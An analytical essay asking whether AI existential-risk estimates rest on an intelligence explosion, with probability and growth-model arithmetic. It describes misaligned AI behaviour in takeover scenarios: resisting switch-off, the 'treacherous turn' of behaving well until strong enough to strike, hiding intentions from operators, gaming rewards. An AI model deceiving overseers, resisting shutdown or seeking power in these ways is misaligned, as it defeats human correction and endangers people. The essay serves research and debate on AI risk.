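# Do estimates of existential risk from AI depend on an intelligence explosion?

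## The dispute and its terms

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A number of them have estimated the probability, in some cases at 10% or more within this century. The best-known argument for taking the danger seriously begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones again, until machines are far more intelligent than people. Critics, most prominently the philosopher David Thorstad, argue that such an explosion is unlikely. If they are right, how far should an estimate of, say, 10% fall?

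As a matter of arithmetic, ruling out an intelligence explosion could leave a forecaster's estimate of existential risk anywhere between a tenth of its original value and its full original value. The result depends on how dangerous the forecaster thinks advanced AI would be without an explosion.

### The basic terms

The usual definition of existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a main text in this debate. The definition covers extinction and also disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, even if nobody dies. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation recovered. A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by some date. The dates vary, and a few estimates cover only extinction, so similar figures may not measure the same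 thing.

Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Writers call the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and they disagree about how long it would last. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years, and thinks it highly likely that the takeoff will be one or the other. Speed matters to risk because a slow takeoff would give people and rival AI projects time to react.

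AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its designers did not intend and would not want. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a small case that has already occurred, in a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for collecting points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, and it steered the boat in circles to keep collecting them. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is about a misaligned system too powerful for people to correct. An intelligence explosion is one account of how a system would gain that much power.

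Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the phrase very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, where an AI system builds a new system instead of altering itself, and where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense the process has already begun, since developers use AI to help write the code for new AI systems. Critics can accept this and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

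An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating growth in AI capability, driven by recursive self-improvement. The singularity hypothesis is the stronger claim that an explosion will happen and will continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad builds the hypothesis from three parts: general intelligence as the quantity that grows, a sustained acceleration in its growth, and a resulting break in human history. Someone could therefore accept recursive self-improvement, and even expect a short explosion, but reject the singularity hypothesis because they think growth will level off early.

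### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Such a machine would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is one such kind of work, it could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Ord notes that the argument contains an unstated repetition, in which each system creates a successor that is a better designer than itself.

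Good's premises do not establish his conclusion. They give a reason to expect a better machine after the first one, but not how much better it will be or how long it will take to build. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, and the fourth 2.5% better than the third, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a superior successor, as Good supposed, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires the further assumption that the gains stay steady or increase and that each round does not take much longer than the last. Thorstad's objections, such as that good ideas become harder to find, are to this assumption, not to the possibility of machines that design machines.

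The argument that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic needs a separate premise about what the machines would aim at, and misalignment is that premise. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He thought it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. By contrast, his 1965 paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

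### What it means for an estimate to rest on the hypothesis

The phrase "rests on" can describe a logical, evidential or historical relation, and a successful objection to one may not affect the others.

In the logical case, the singularity hypothesis is a premise without which the argument is invalid. Thorstad reads Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument this way. Roughly, they argue that an intelligence explosion would rapidly produce a superintelligence that humanity could not resist, and that its aims may well conflict with human survival. Without the explosion, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect an irresistible system. The conclusion could still be true, and a reader who rejects this argument still has to consider the other reasons to believe it.

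In the evidential case, the hypothesis would make a catastrophe more likely if it were true, but a catastrophe could also happen if it were false. Bales and colleagues treat the hypothesis this way. They call it "one reason" to expect AI systems with far more than human capability, and they list two other ways in which AI might acquire dangerous power. Because software is easy to copy, the number of capable systems could grow very large, and if those systems cooperated, they might seize power through their numbers. People might also hand power over voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Both routes require capable machines, but not machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

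In the historical case, the hypothesis explains why people first came to worry, but the record is mixed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, includes a 1951 text in which the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The fear of a takeover is therefore older than Good's version of the mechanism, which he described eight years later, although Turing also expected the change to be quick. More recently, Thorstad told Jacob Haimes in an October 2025 podcast interview, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that the hypothesis was already losing some of its popularity around 2021, while other arguments for concern were improving. Someone who first became worried by reading Bostrom may now hold the same opinion for different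 reasons, in which case the opinion's origin is no objection to it.

### Two forecasters

Probability theory offers a measure of evidential dependence. Let X be an existential catastrophe caused by AI before some date, and let S be the singularity hypothesis. Then:

P(X) = P(X|S)P(S) + P(X|not S)P(not S)

Here P(X|S) is the probability of catastrophe if the hypothesis is true, and P(X|not S) is the probability if it is false. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is. "Not S" is a broad category that includes worlds in which AI never reaches human level, worlds in which it gradually passes that level over decades, and worlds in which it advances very fast for a few years and then stalls.

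Suppose forecaster A thinks an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous and that AI without one would be fairly safe. Forecaster B thinks advanced AI is dangerous either way, and only somewhat more so after an explosion. Both initially give the singularity hypothesis a probability of 10%, then lower it to 1% after reading its critics.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the hypothesis is true | 50% | 15% |
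| Risk if the hypothesis is false | 2% | 10% |
| Total risk when P(S) is 10% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Total risk when P(S) is 1% | 2.5% | 10.05% |

For A, lowering P(S) from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the total from 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.068 to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0248, a fall of more than 60%. For B, the same change reduces the total by less than half a percentage point. The total moves by the change in P(S) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional risks, which is 48 percentage points for A and 5 for B. If the hypothesis were certainly false, the total would still be 2% for A and 10% for B.

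Two forecasters can give the same overall risk but differ in how much it depends on an intelligence explosion. Suppose both put the risk at 10% and the probability of the hypothesis at 10%. One puts the risk at 82% with an explosion and 2% without, while the other puts it at 10% in either case. After the same reduction of P(S) to 1%, the first should lower the overall estimate to 2.8% and the second should keep it at 10%. A forecaster who regards catastrophe as certain after an explosion and impossible otherwise should go from 10% to 1%. One who thinks an explosion would make humanity safer should raise the estimate. The dispute is over which of these patterns best describes real forecasters.

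Some critics would object to any such calculation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. They argue that such numbers seem objective and give authority to whoever issues them, although the events are too complex and speculative to calculate. That is a fair complaint about the inputs, since there is no record of past intelligence explosions from which to measure P(X|S). It has less force against the formula, which people who already have an estimate can use to work out how much to lower it if they change their mind about S.

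### What the critics claim, and the replies

In the published article, Thorstad says that the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, due to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, uses the singularity hypothesis as a key claim, and that denying the hypothesis is a promising way to resist the argument. Thorstad acknowledges that several authors, including Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, have set out to argue for the risk without the hypothesis. Thorstad commends these efforts but adds that they face further hurdles, because it would be harder for slower and less powerful AI to overwhelm humanity. The article does not claim that every estimate of the risk depends on an intelligence explosion.

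The earlier working paper of the same title came closer to attacking particular numbers. In it, Thorstad (2022) listed Toby Ord's estimate of 10% by 2100, William MacAskill's of 3%, and a figure of 5% for outright extinction from participants at an Oxford conference. He wrote that such figures lack "a firm scientific basis" to the extent that they depend on arguments like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's. The published article leaves the three figures out of its discussion of risk. Riley Harris's summary of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that issued the working paper, keeps a similar condition. Because of this condition, the criticism applies to Ord's and MacAskill's estimates if they reason like forecaster A, but mostly does not if they reason like forecaster B.

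The two versions also differ in how much doubt they recommend. In 2022 Thorstad thought it appropriate to place "very low credence" in the hypothesis until its advocates produce much better evidence, and in 2024 "low credence". Thorstad believes, and told Haimes, that people have exaggerated the existential risk from AI, but this broader opinion also draws on other work.

The people on the other side hold different positions. Bostrom argues that a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely and could let a single AI system dominate the world. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from Good's paragraph and treats the explosion as a problem about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, that is, on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers published an influential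 defence of the hypothesis in 2010. Carlsmith puts the risk above 10% by 2070, using an argument that does not assume an explosion. Bales and colleagues review the debate and conclude that neither proponents nor critics of the hypothesis have made a fully convincing case.

Another reply, *Rebooting the Singularity* by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, concedes part of the criticism. It distinguishes the strong hypothesis from a weak singularity hypothesis, on which AI's contribution to AI research will bring a period of rapid progress, but with less extreme and less prolonged growth than the strong version predicts. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and considerably easier to defend, though they also defend the strong version with empirical evidence and a mathematical model. In the interview with Haimes, Thorstad said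 that the weak version is an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion, and that people use the word "weak" to back away from what they used to say.

That may be a fair complaint about how some people argue, but whether a claim is new or old makes no difference to a risk estimate. Someone who thinks rapid progress short of a singularity is both likely and dangerous has a high P(X|not S) and is a type B forecaster. Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be dangerous, not all of which require an intelligence explosion. It could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond. A single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all later systems. Larger jumps between models would deprive people of the chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful ones, and a leading developer could pull so far ahead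 of its rivals that the winner takes all. How strongly each reason applies would depend on how much faster progress became.

The weak hypothesis also shows that the example of the two forecasters was too simple, because it held the conditional risks fixed while P(S) fell. Evidence against a singularity may also be evidence against milder accelerations. Suppose that forecaster B's 10% for "not S" averages two equally likely cases: 14% in worlds of rapid but limited progress, and 6% in worlds where AI hardly speeds up AI research at all. B then reads that each advance in AI takes more effort than the last, and comes to think the slow worlds are three times as likely as the rapid ones. The average drops to 8%, and B's total drops to about 8.1%, whereas doubting the singularity alone lowered it only to 10.05%. An objection to the strong hypothesis can therefore lower even B's estimate, if it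 also counts against the more modest growth on which B relies.

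## What the intelligence explosion does in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the intelligence explosion to explain how an AI system could become too powerful for humanity to stop, and they add separate premises about its goals. In outline, the argument of *Superintelligence* runs as follows:

1. Soon after an AI system reaches roughly human level, self-improvement makes it superintelligent.
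2. The project that built it is then so far ahead of its rivals that it has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete domination of the world.
3. The system uses this advantage to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top level of world order.
4. The system's final goals could be almost anything, because a high level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
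5. Almost any final goal gives the system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off (the instrumental convergence thesis).
6. Unless the designers managed to give the system the right goals, the likely outcome is an existential catastrophe.

### From self-improvement to a singleton

To explain the growth premise, Yudkowsky uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction would have died away with k below 1, but k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky wants to know the corresponding number for AI systems that work on improving themselves.

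If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power and a million artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson. An explosion requires k to be far above 1.

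The delay between rounds also matters. The reaction in the Chicago reactor grew slowly because it relied on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. Without that delay, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI system could avoid delay by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, instead of waiting for new chip factories. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a system that has improved itself this way can predict the structure of proteins. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build molecular machinery, and soon makes its own advanced technology.

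One part of this scenario has since happened without an intelligence explosion. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures well enough to start replacing other methods. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that it had not much affected the real world, where bureaucracy takes up most of the time needed to deploy something like a vaccine. So AI can reach at least some of the scenario's abilities through ordinary progress, but an impressive scientific ability does not by itself bring much power.

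Bostrom explains how intelligence could lead to power by listing "cognitive superpowers": strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity, and skill at improving intelligence itself. A system that far outdid humanity at these tasks could acquire money, allies and weapons even if it began as software on a single computer. This step of the argument depends on the system's final capabilities and would hold equally well if the system took fifty years to reach them.

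By contrast, the claim that one project would dominate depends on how long a project's lead is compared with the takeoff. Suppose that a superintelligence is 1,000 times as capable as human-level AI on some scale, that capability grows at a constant percentage rate between the two, and that the second-best project is always six months behind the best. If the takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before its rival starts and is 1,000 times as capable during that time. If the takeoff lasts a year, the leader is at most about 32 times as capable (the square root of 1,000). If it lasts thirty years, six months is one sixtieth of the takeoff, and the leader is only about 12% more capable.

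### The system's goals

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom defends it by treating intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, which a system could apply to making paperclips as well as to curing diseases. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people establish this modest claim and then reason as if they had shown that dangerous goals are likely. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar point in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He noted that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one of them open, but nobody should expect engineers to build planes that way. Similarly, the likelihood of dangerous goals depends on which goals AI development tends to produce.

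The case for instrumental convergence is that some things are useful for nearly every goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems, which could use money to hire assistants and buy computers. They also report doubts about particular items on Bostrom's list. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. If so, the systems with the strongest drive to preserve their goals would tend not to start an intelligence explosion, although their developers might start one anyway. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a system could seek some power without seeking enough to destroy humanity. States, for example, seek power, but not all of them try to wipe out their competitors.

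These serious questions about the argument don't depend on how fast AI improves. A system with harmful goals has the same reasons to seek power whether its designers took a week or a century to build it.

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a well-known objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that each premise is true only under a different meaning of "intelligence". To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that as pointless, and presumably a superintelligence could too. The second premise, orthogonality, holds for instrumental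 intelligence, which is skill at pursuing a fixed goal. But a chess program has plenty of that skill within its own domain and has no information about the world beyond the board.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the standard argument survives. Bales and colleagues point out that some people have threatened large parts of humanity without undergoing any moral transformation, so general intelligence can clearly coexist with dangerous goals. A system can also reflect on a goal without giving it up. It has to judge any change of goal by some standard, and if that standard is its present goal, it will usually decide against the change. It can also learn that people may switch it off, and plan around that, without sharing their values. Müller and Cannon have shown that defenders of the argument need to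 say more about why a very broad understanding of the world would leave a system's goals unchanged, but not that the argument is invalid.

They call the first premise of their version of the argument the "singularity claim", but it does not mention self-improvement or speed. Someone could accept it while expecting superintelligence to arrive gradually over a hundred years.

### A takeoff that lasts decades

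Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three claims in *Superintelligence* that depend on a sudden jump in capability: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and that a "treacherous turn" is likely. In a treacherous turn, a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being corrected, then turns on people once it is strong enough to win.

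A takeoff lasting decades would weaken all three. The Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, expected that developers would license copies of their systems and that competitors would have time to catch up, which would keep something closer to the existing balance of power. A treacherous turn by one system would then do less damage. Garfinkel adds that weaker systems would probably make clumsy attempts at deception first. In a small example, a simulated robot hand had already learned by 2020 to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be gripping it. With millions of AI systems in use, people would probably notice such behaviour long before any one system could destroy the world, and they could also use some systems to monitor others.

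| Part of the argument | What it needs | Effect of a takeoff lasting decades |
|---|---|---|
| One project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Speed, or an unusually long lead | Rivals have time to catch up |
| One AI system forms a singleton | A decisive advantage, however gained | Less likely, though many AI systems could still displace people together |
| Cognitive superpowers | A high final level of capability | They arrive later, probably in several systems |
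| Orthogonality | Neither | None |
| Instrumental convergence | Neither, but the system must be able to plan | None, though people can test for it in weaker systems |
| People cannot correct mistakes in time | Speed, or a sudden change in what AI can do | Earlier failures give warnings |

Warnings help only if people can act on them. Garfinkel compares the situation to climate change, where decades of notice have been useful but have not solved the problem. In a discussion of Adamczewski's summary, one reader imagined decades of worsening AI accidents, with governments arguing over each one and some countries banning the research while others sped it up. Another reader thought that early misalignment might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people would keep using the systems because they were "aligned enough" to be worth having.

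The second reader also pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most powerful AI system and the next most powerful, while losing control to AI in general depends on the gap between AI systems and people. In the thirty-year takeoff above, the leading project is never more than 12% ahead of its rival, but by the end both have systems 1,000 times as capable as human-level AI. A slow takeoff therefore removes most of the reason to expect a single dominant AI system, but much less of the reason to expect that people will lose control.

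### Whether the case for risk has moved on

Adamczewski claims that newer arguments for AI risk no longer rely on a sudden jump. The leading example comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. His *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the familiar image of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano thinks failure will probably look different. In one part of his account, people use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure, which gradually diverges from what they want. In the other, training favours systems that seek influence, because such systems tend to spread, and these systems eventually come into conflict with humans. Neither part requires one project to leap ahead of the others.

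Christiano's argument no longer depends on an intelligence explosion, but he still expects something like one. In comments below the post, he describes a fast takeoff as one of several things that would make the problem worse, which fits Adamczewski's account. But he also expects AI capable of catastrophe to come "only shortly before the singularity", and agrees that a takeover by robots would follow soon after things went wrong, perhaps within about a year. Even his "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. In a 2018 essay that Yudkowsky quotes in their exchange, Christiano defines it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

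Adamczewski's term "discontinuity" also covers something different from an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement could produce very fast but smooth growth. A single new idea could also suddenly make AI much more capable, even if AI had done none of the research. Yudkowsky argues for this second possibility by saying that a fairly small change to the brains of chimpanzee-like ancestors gave humans abilities that extend to building nuclear plants. Evidence of falling returns to AI research would count more strongly against an intelligence explosion than against a lucky discovery.

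Not everyone changed their view, and Yudkowsky was still defending a sudden takeoff in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson had already argued for a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2008, and that Christiano revived some of Hanson's points a decade later. *Superintelligence* also has a long discussion of worlds in which several powers develop advanced AI together. The change happened partly because people who had always expected gradual progress became prominent among those worried about AI.

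Giving up the premise can greatly lower an estimate, as Garfinkel's case shows. He became interested in AI risk by reading *Superintelligence*, whose argument convinced him. By 2020 he put the chance of a really large jump in capability below 10%, and his probability for an existential catastrophe caused by an AI accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He mainly criticized what he calls the "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world until a system about as capable as a person suddenly appears. That scenario has since become hard to believe, because AI systems took on a wide range of work before any could match people at everything. Garfinkel treated a rapid climb from human level to superintelligence as a separate question.

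Doubts about speed explain only part of the tenfold fall, however. Garfinkel had two other objections, both of which would lower the risk even if an explosion were certain. One was the point about aeroplane windows. The other was that making a system capable and giving it the right goals are usually part of the same job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust might rip open the cushions to get at the dust inside, and nobody would want to use it until its designers had taught it better. Garfinkel also compared his position to finding gaps in a mathematical proof, which is a reason to stop relying on the proof but does not show that the theorem is false.

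### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everybody. An intelligence explosion is one way somebody might build one, but the claim would apply equally to a superintelligence that came from decades of ordinary research. In the book's illustrative story, the AI system delays creating a smarter successor because it does not yet know how to make the successor share its goals. In the meantime, it gains a great deal of power over people.

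*The Problem*, an essay the institute published the same year, also gives a reason other than self-improvement to expect superintelligence. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have far more memory than a brain. According to the essay, an AI system that could do everything the smartest people can do would therefore drastically outperform them. The essay also describes AI overtaking people very soon after matching them as a common pattern. One commenter replied that the pattern had not held in chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming, and that it seemed true of Go only on a selective reading of the record. A more sympathetic reader agreed that the wording was exaggerated but thought the basic point was sound.

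The book relies more heavily on suddenness when it argues that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Designers can learn from a failure with a weaker system, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure with a system that can kill everyone. Gradualists reply that designers would get practice from a long series of slightly weaker systems. If each system closely resembled the last, methods that worked on one would probably work on the next, perhaps with adjustments.

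Yudkowsky had already answered this in the exchange with Christiano. He argued that gradual technical progress can have sudden effects. An AI system that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, while one that can hide everything has reason to strike. The technical difference between the two might be small, and the operators would see good behaviour until the strike. Yudkowsky included recursive self-improvement among his reasons to expect sudden effects, but warned against treating any one such scenario as the "lynchpin" of his position.

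This reply works best if AI systems judge their own abilities well. Garfinkel thinks some would not. Children lie for years before they become good at it, and adults catch many of the lies. Similarly, if there are many AI systems, some will misjudge what they can hide, and their operators will discover the deception. The remaining disagreement is whether a fix that works on a system people can catch deceiving them would also work on one they can't. The fix could fail after thirty years of slow progress as well as after a month of explosive growth, though thirty years would give researchers much more time to find out whether it works.

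## The singularity hypothesis as a claim about growth

Researchers could have a month or thirty years, depending on how quickly AI improves once AI systems do most of the research. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the singularity hypothesis's claims about how fast intelligence would grow after that, and for how long.

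Thorstad's hypothesis has three parts: general intelligence, a sustained acceleration in its growth, and a resulting break in human history. The third part determines how much growth the hypothesis requires. The break comes when machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's future. Two advocates, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, put the minimum intelligence needed at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, so a thousandfold increase is a convenient benchmark for comparing growth assumptions.

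### Linear, exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year, and one that grows exponentially gains the same percentage every year. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, fast enough that the quantity goes to infinity at a finite date. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, illustrates the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth with 2^t, which is finite at every time t, and 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

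Exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without causing a "wealth explosion". For this reason, most writers on the intelligence explosion have assumed something faster, usually hyperbolic growth. Still, twenty years is not long for society to adjust to machines a thousand times as capable as today's, and an argument for risk that relies only on that speed does not require hyperbolic growth.

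Thorstad mainly warns that rapid growth tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model published in 1960 it grows hyperbolically to infinity by 2026. In 2026 the population is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore has to show both that growth is rapid now and that it will stay rapid through several orders of magnitude.

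As Ord notes, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the pattern that produces a hyperbola. That pattern held through an enormous increase before it broke, even though the forecast of an infinite population was absurd. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is that a hyperbola might fit the growth of AI well for a while, which could be enough even if the period is short, provided the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

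"Exponential growth in intelligence", which Thorstad counts as enough for the hypothesis, has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a scale. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes linear if the scale of intelligence is logarithmic. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. A curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, however, does so on either scale.

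### Bostrom's growth model

Bostrom sets out a hyperbolic model in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. Its basic equation is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit.

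In the simplest case, recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the system does all the design work itself, so optimization power equals its intelligence, I. Then dI/dt = I/k, so I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting intelligence. This growth is only exponential, and it is slow if k is large.

To get a hyperbola, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next unit. People supply a constant amount of optimization power, c, and the system adds I. The equation becomes:

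dI/dt = (c + I) × I

While I is tiny compared with c, this is close to dI/dt = cI, which is exponential. Bostrom supposes that intelligence doubles every 18 months in this early period, so c is ln 2 per 18 months, or about 0.0385 per month. The explosion begins at what Bostrom calls the crossover, where I = c and the system contributes as much design effort as everyone else together. From then on, the number of months it takes to reach x times the crossover level is:

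t = 18 × log₂(2x / (1 + x))

In the model, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, grows tenfold after 15.5 months, and grows a thousandfold about 19 hours before the 18-month mark. However large x becomes, 2x/(1 + x) stays below 2, so intelligence reaches every finite level before 18 months, when the model diverges. Bostrom adds that physical limits would stop the process before then.

These results depend heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. The table below varies that assumption for a system that does all its own design work and initially improves at 100% a year.

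| Recalcitrance | Kind of growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic | 1 year |
| Constant | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| Rises as I^0.1 | Slower than exponential | 10 years |
| Rises as the square root of I | Quadratic | 61 years |
| Rises as I | Linear | 999 years |

A slight rise in recalcitrance rules out exponential growth, but it delays the thousandfold increase by only about three years. A steep rise delays it for centuries. So a critic has to show that the difficulty of each further gain rises steeply, not just that it rises.

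Ord also questions the assumption in such models that improvement is continuous. In practice, each round of designing, building and testing a new system takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and thinks such rapid shrinkage highly unlikely. If Bostrom's equation runs in monthly steps, the system is only about 12 times as intelligent at month 18 as at the crossover, but more than 1,000 times as intelligent by month 23. With six-month steps, it passes 1,000 times by month 42. Ord's result therefore removes the infinity from the model, but the takeoff is still very fast unless the rounds are long.

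### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) turns Good's paragraph into a formal argument that there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and 73 such rounds would multiply intelligence a thousandfold.

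Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, over perhaps a hundred generations. He also allows decades for the last step, and 73 rounds of five months each would take about thirty years. This is a far less demanding claim about speed than Bostrom's 18 months.

The thesis could easily be false, and Chalmers says that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies briefly that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. As an example, he says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

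Thorstad has two objections to this example. First, it is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Critics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer.

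The objection about timing defeats the example, because no single observation could show that returns will hold up over dozens of rounds. The objection about design ability is weaker, because Chalmers anticipates it. He restates the argument without the word "intelligence", so that it covers any ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, such as skill at programming. Thorstad answers that the example still fails, since Turing's machines had no evident ability to design anything and Turing's achievements suggest that the gap between him and an average person was not small. Thorstad is right about Turing's machines, but today's AI systems do have some design ability. Ord lists cases in which AI found better methods for training neural networks and ran experiments to improve AI systems. These cases show the design ability that the Turing example lacked, but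 they do not show that the gains are proportionate.

Walsh similarly objects that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a system better than humans at everything would also be better at AI research. But he calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's, because nobody knows how far intelligence can be improved.

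Yampolskiy also replies to Walsh's point that shrinking gains can add up to a limited total. He notes that some shrinking gains add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually exceeds any number. This is true but gives little support to an explosion, because a system that improved this way would need more than 12,000 generations to become ten times as intelligent as the first. A thousandfold increase would take a number of generations with over 400 digits.

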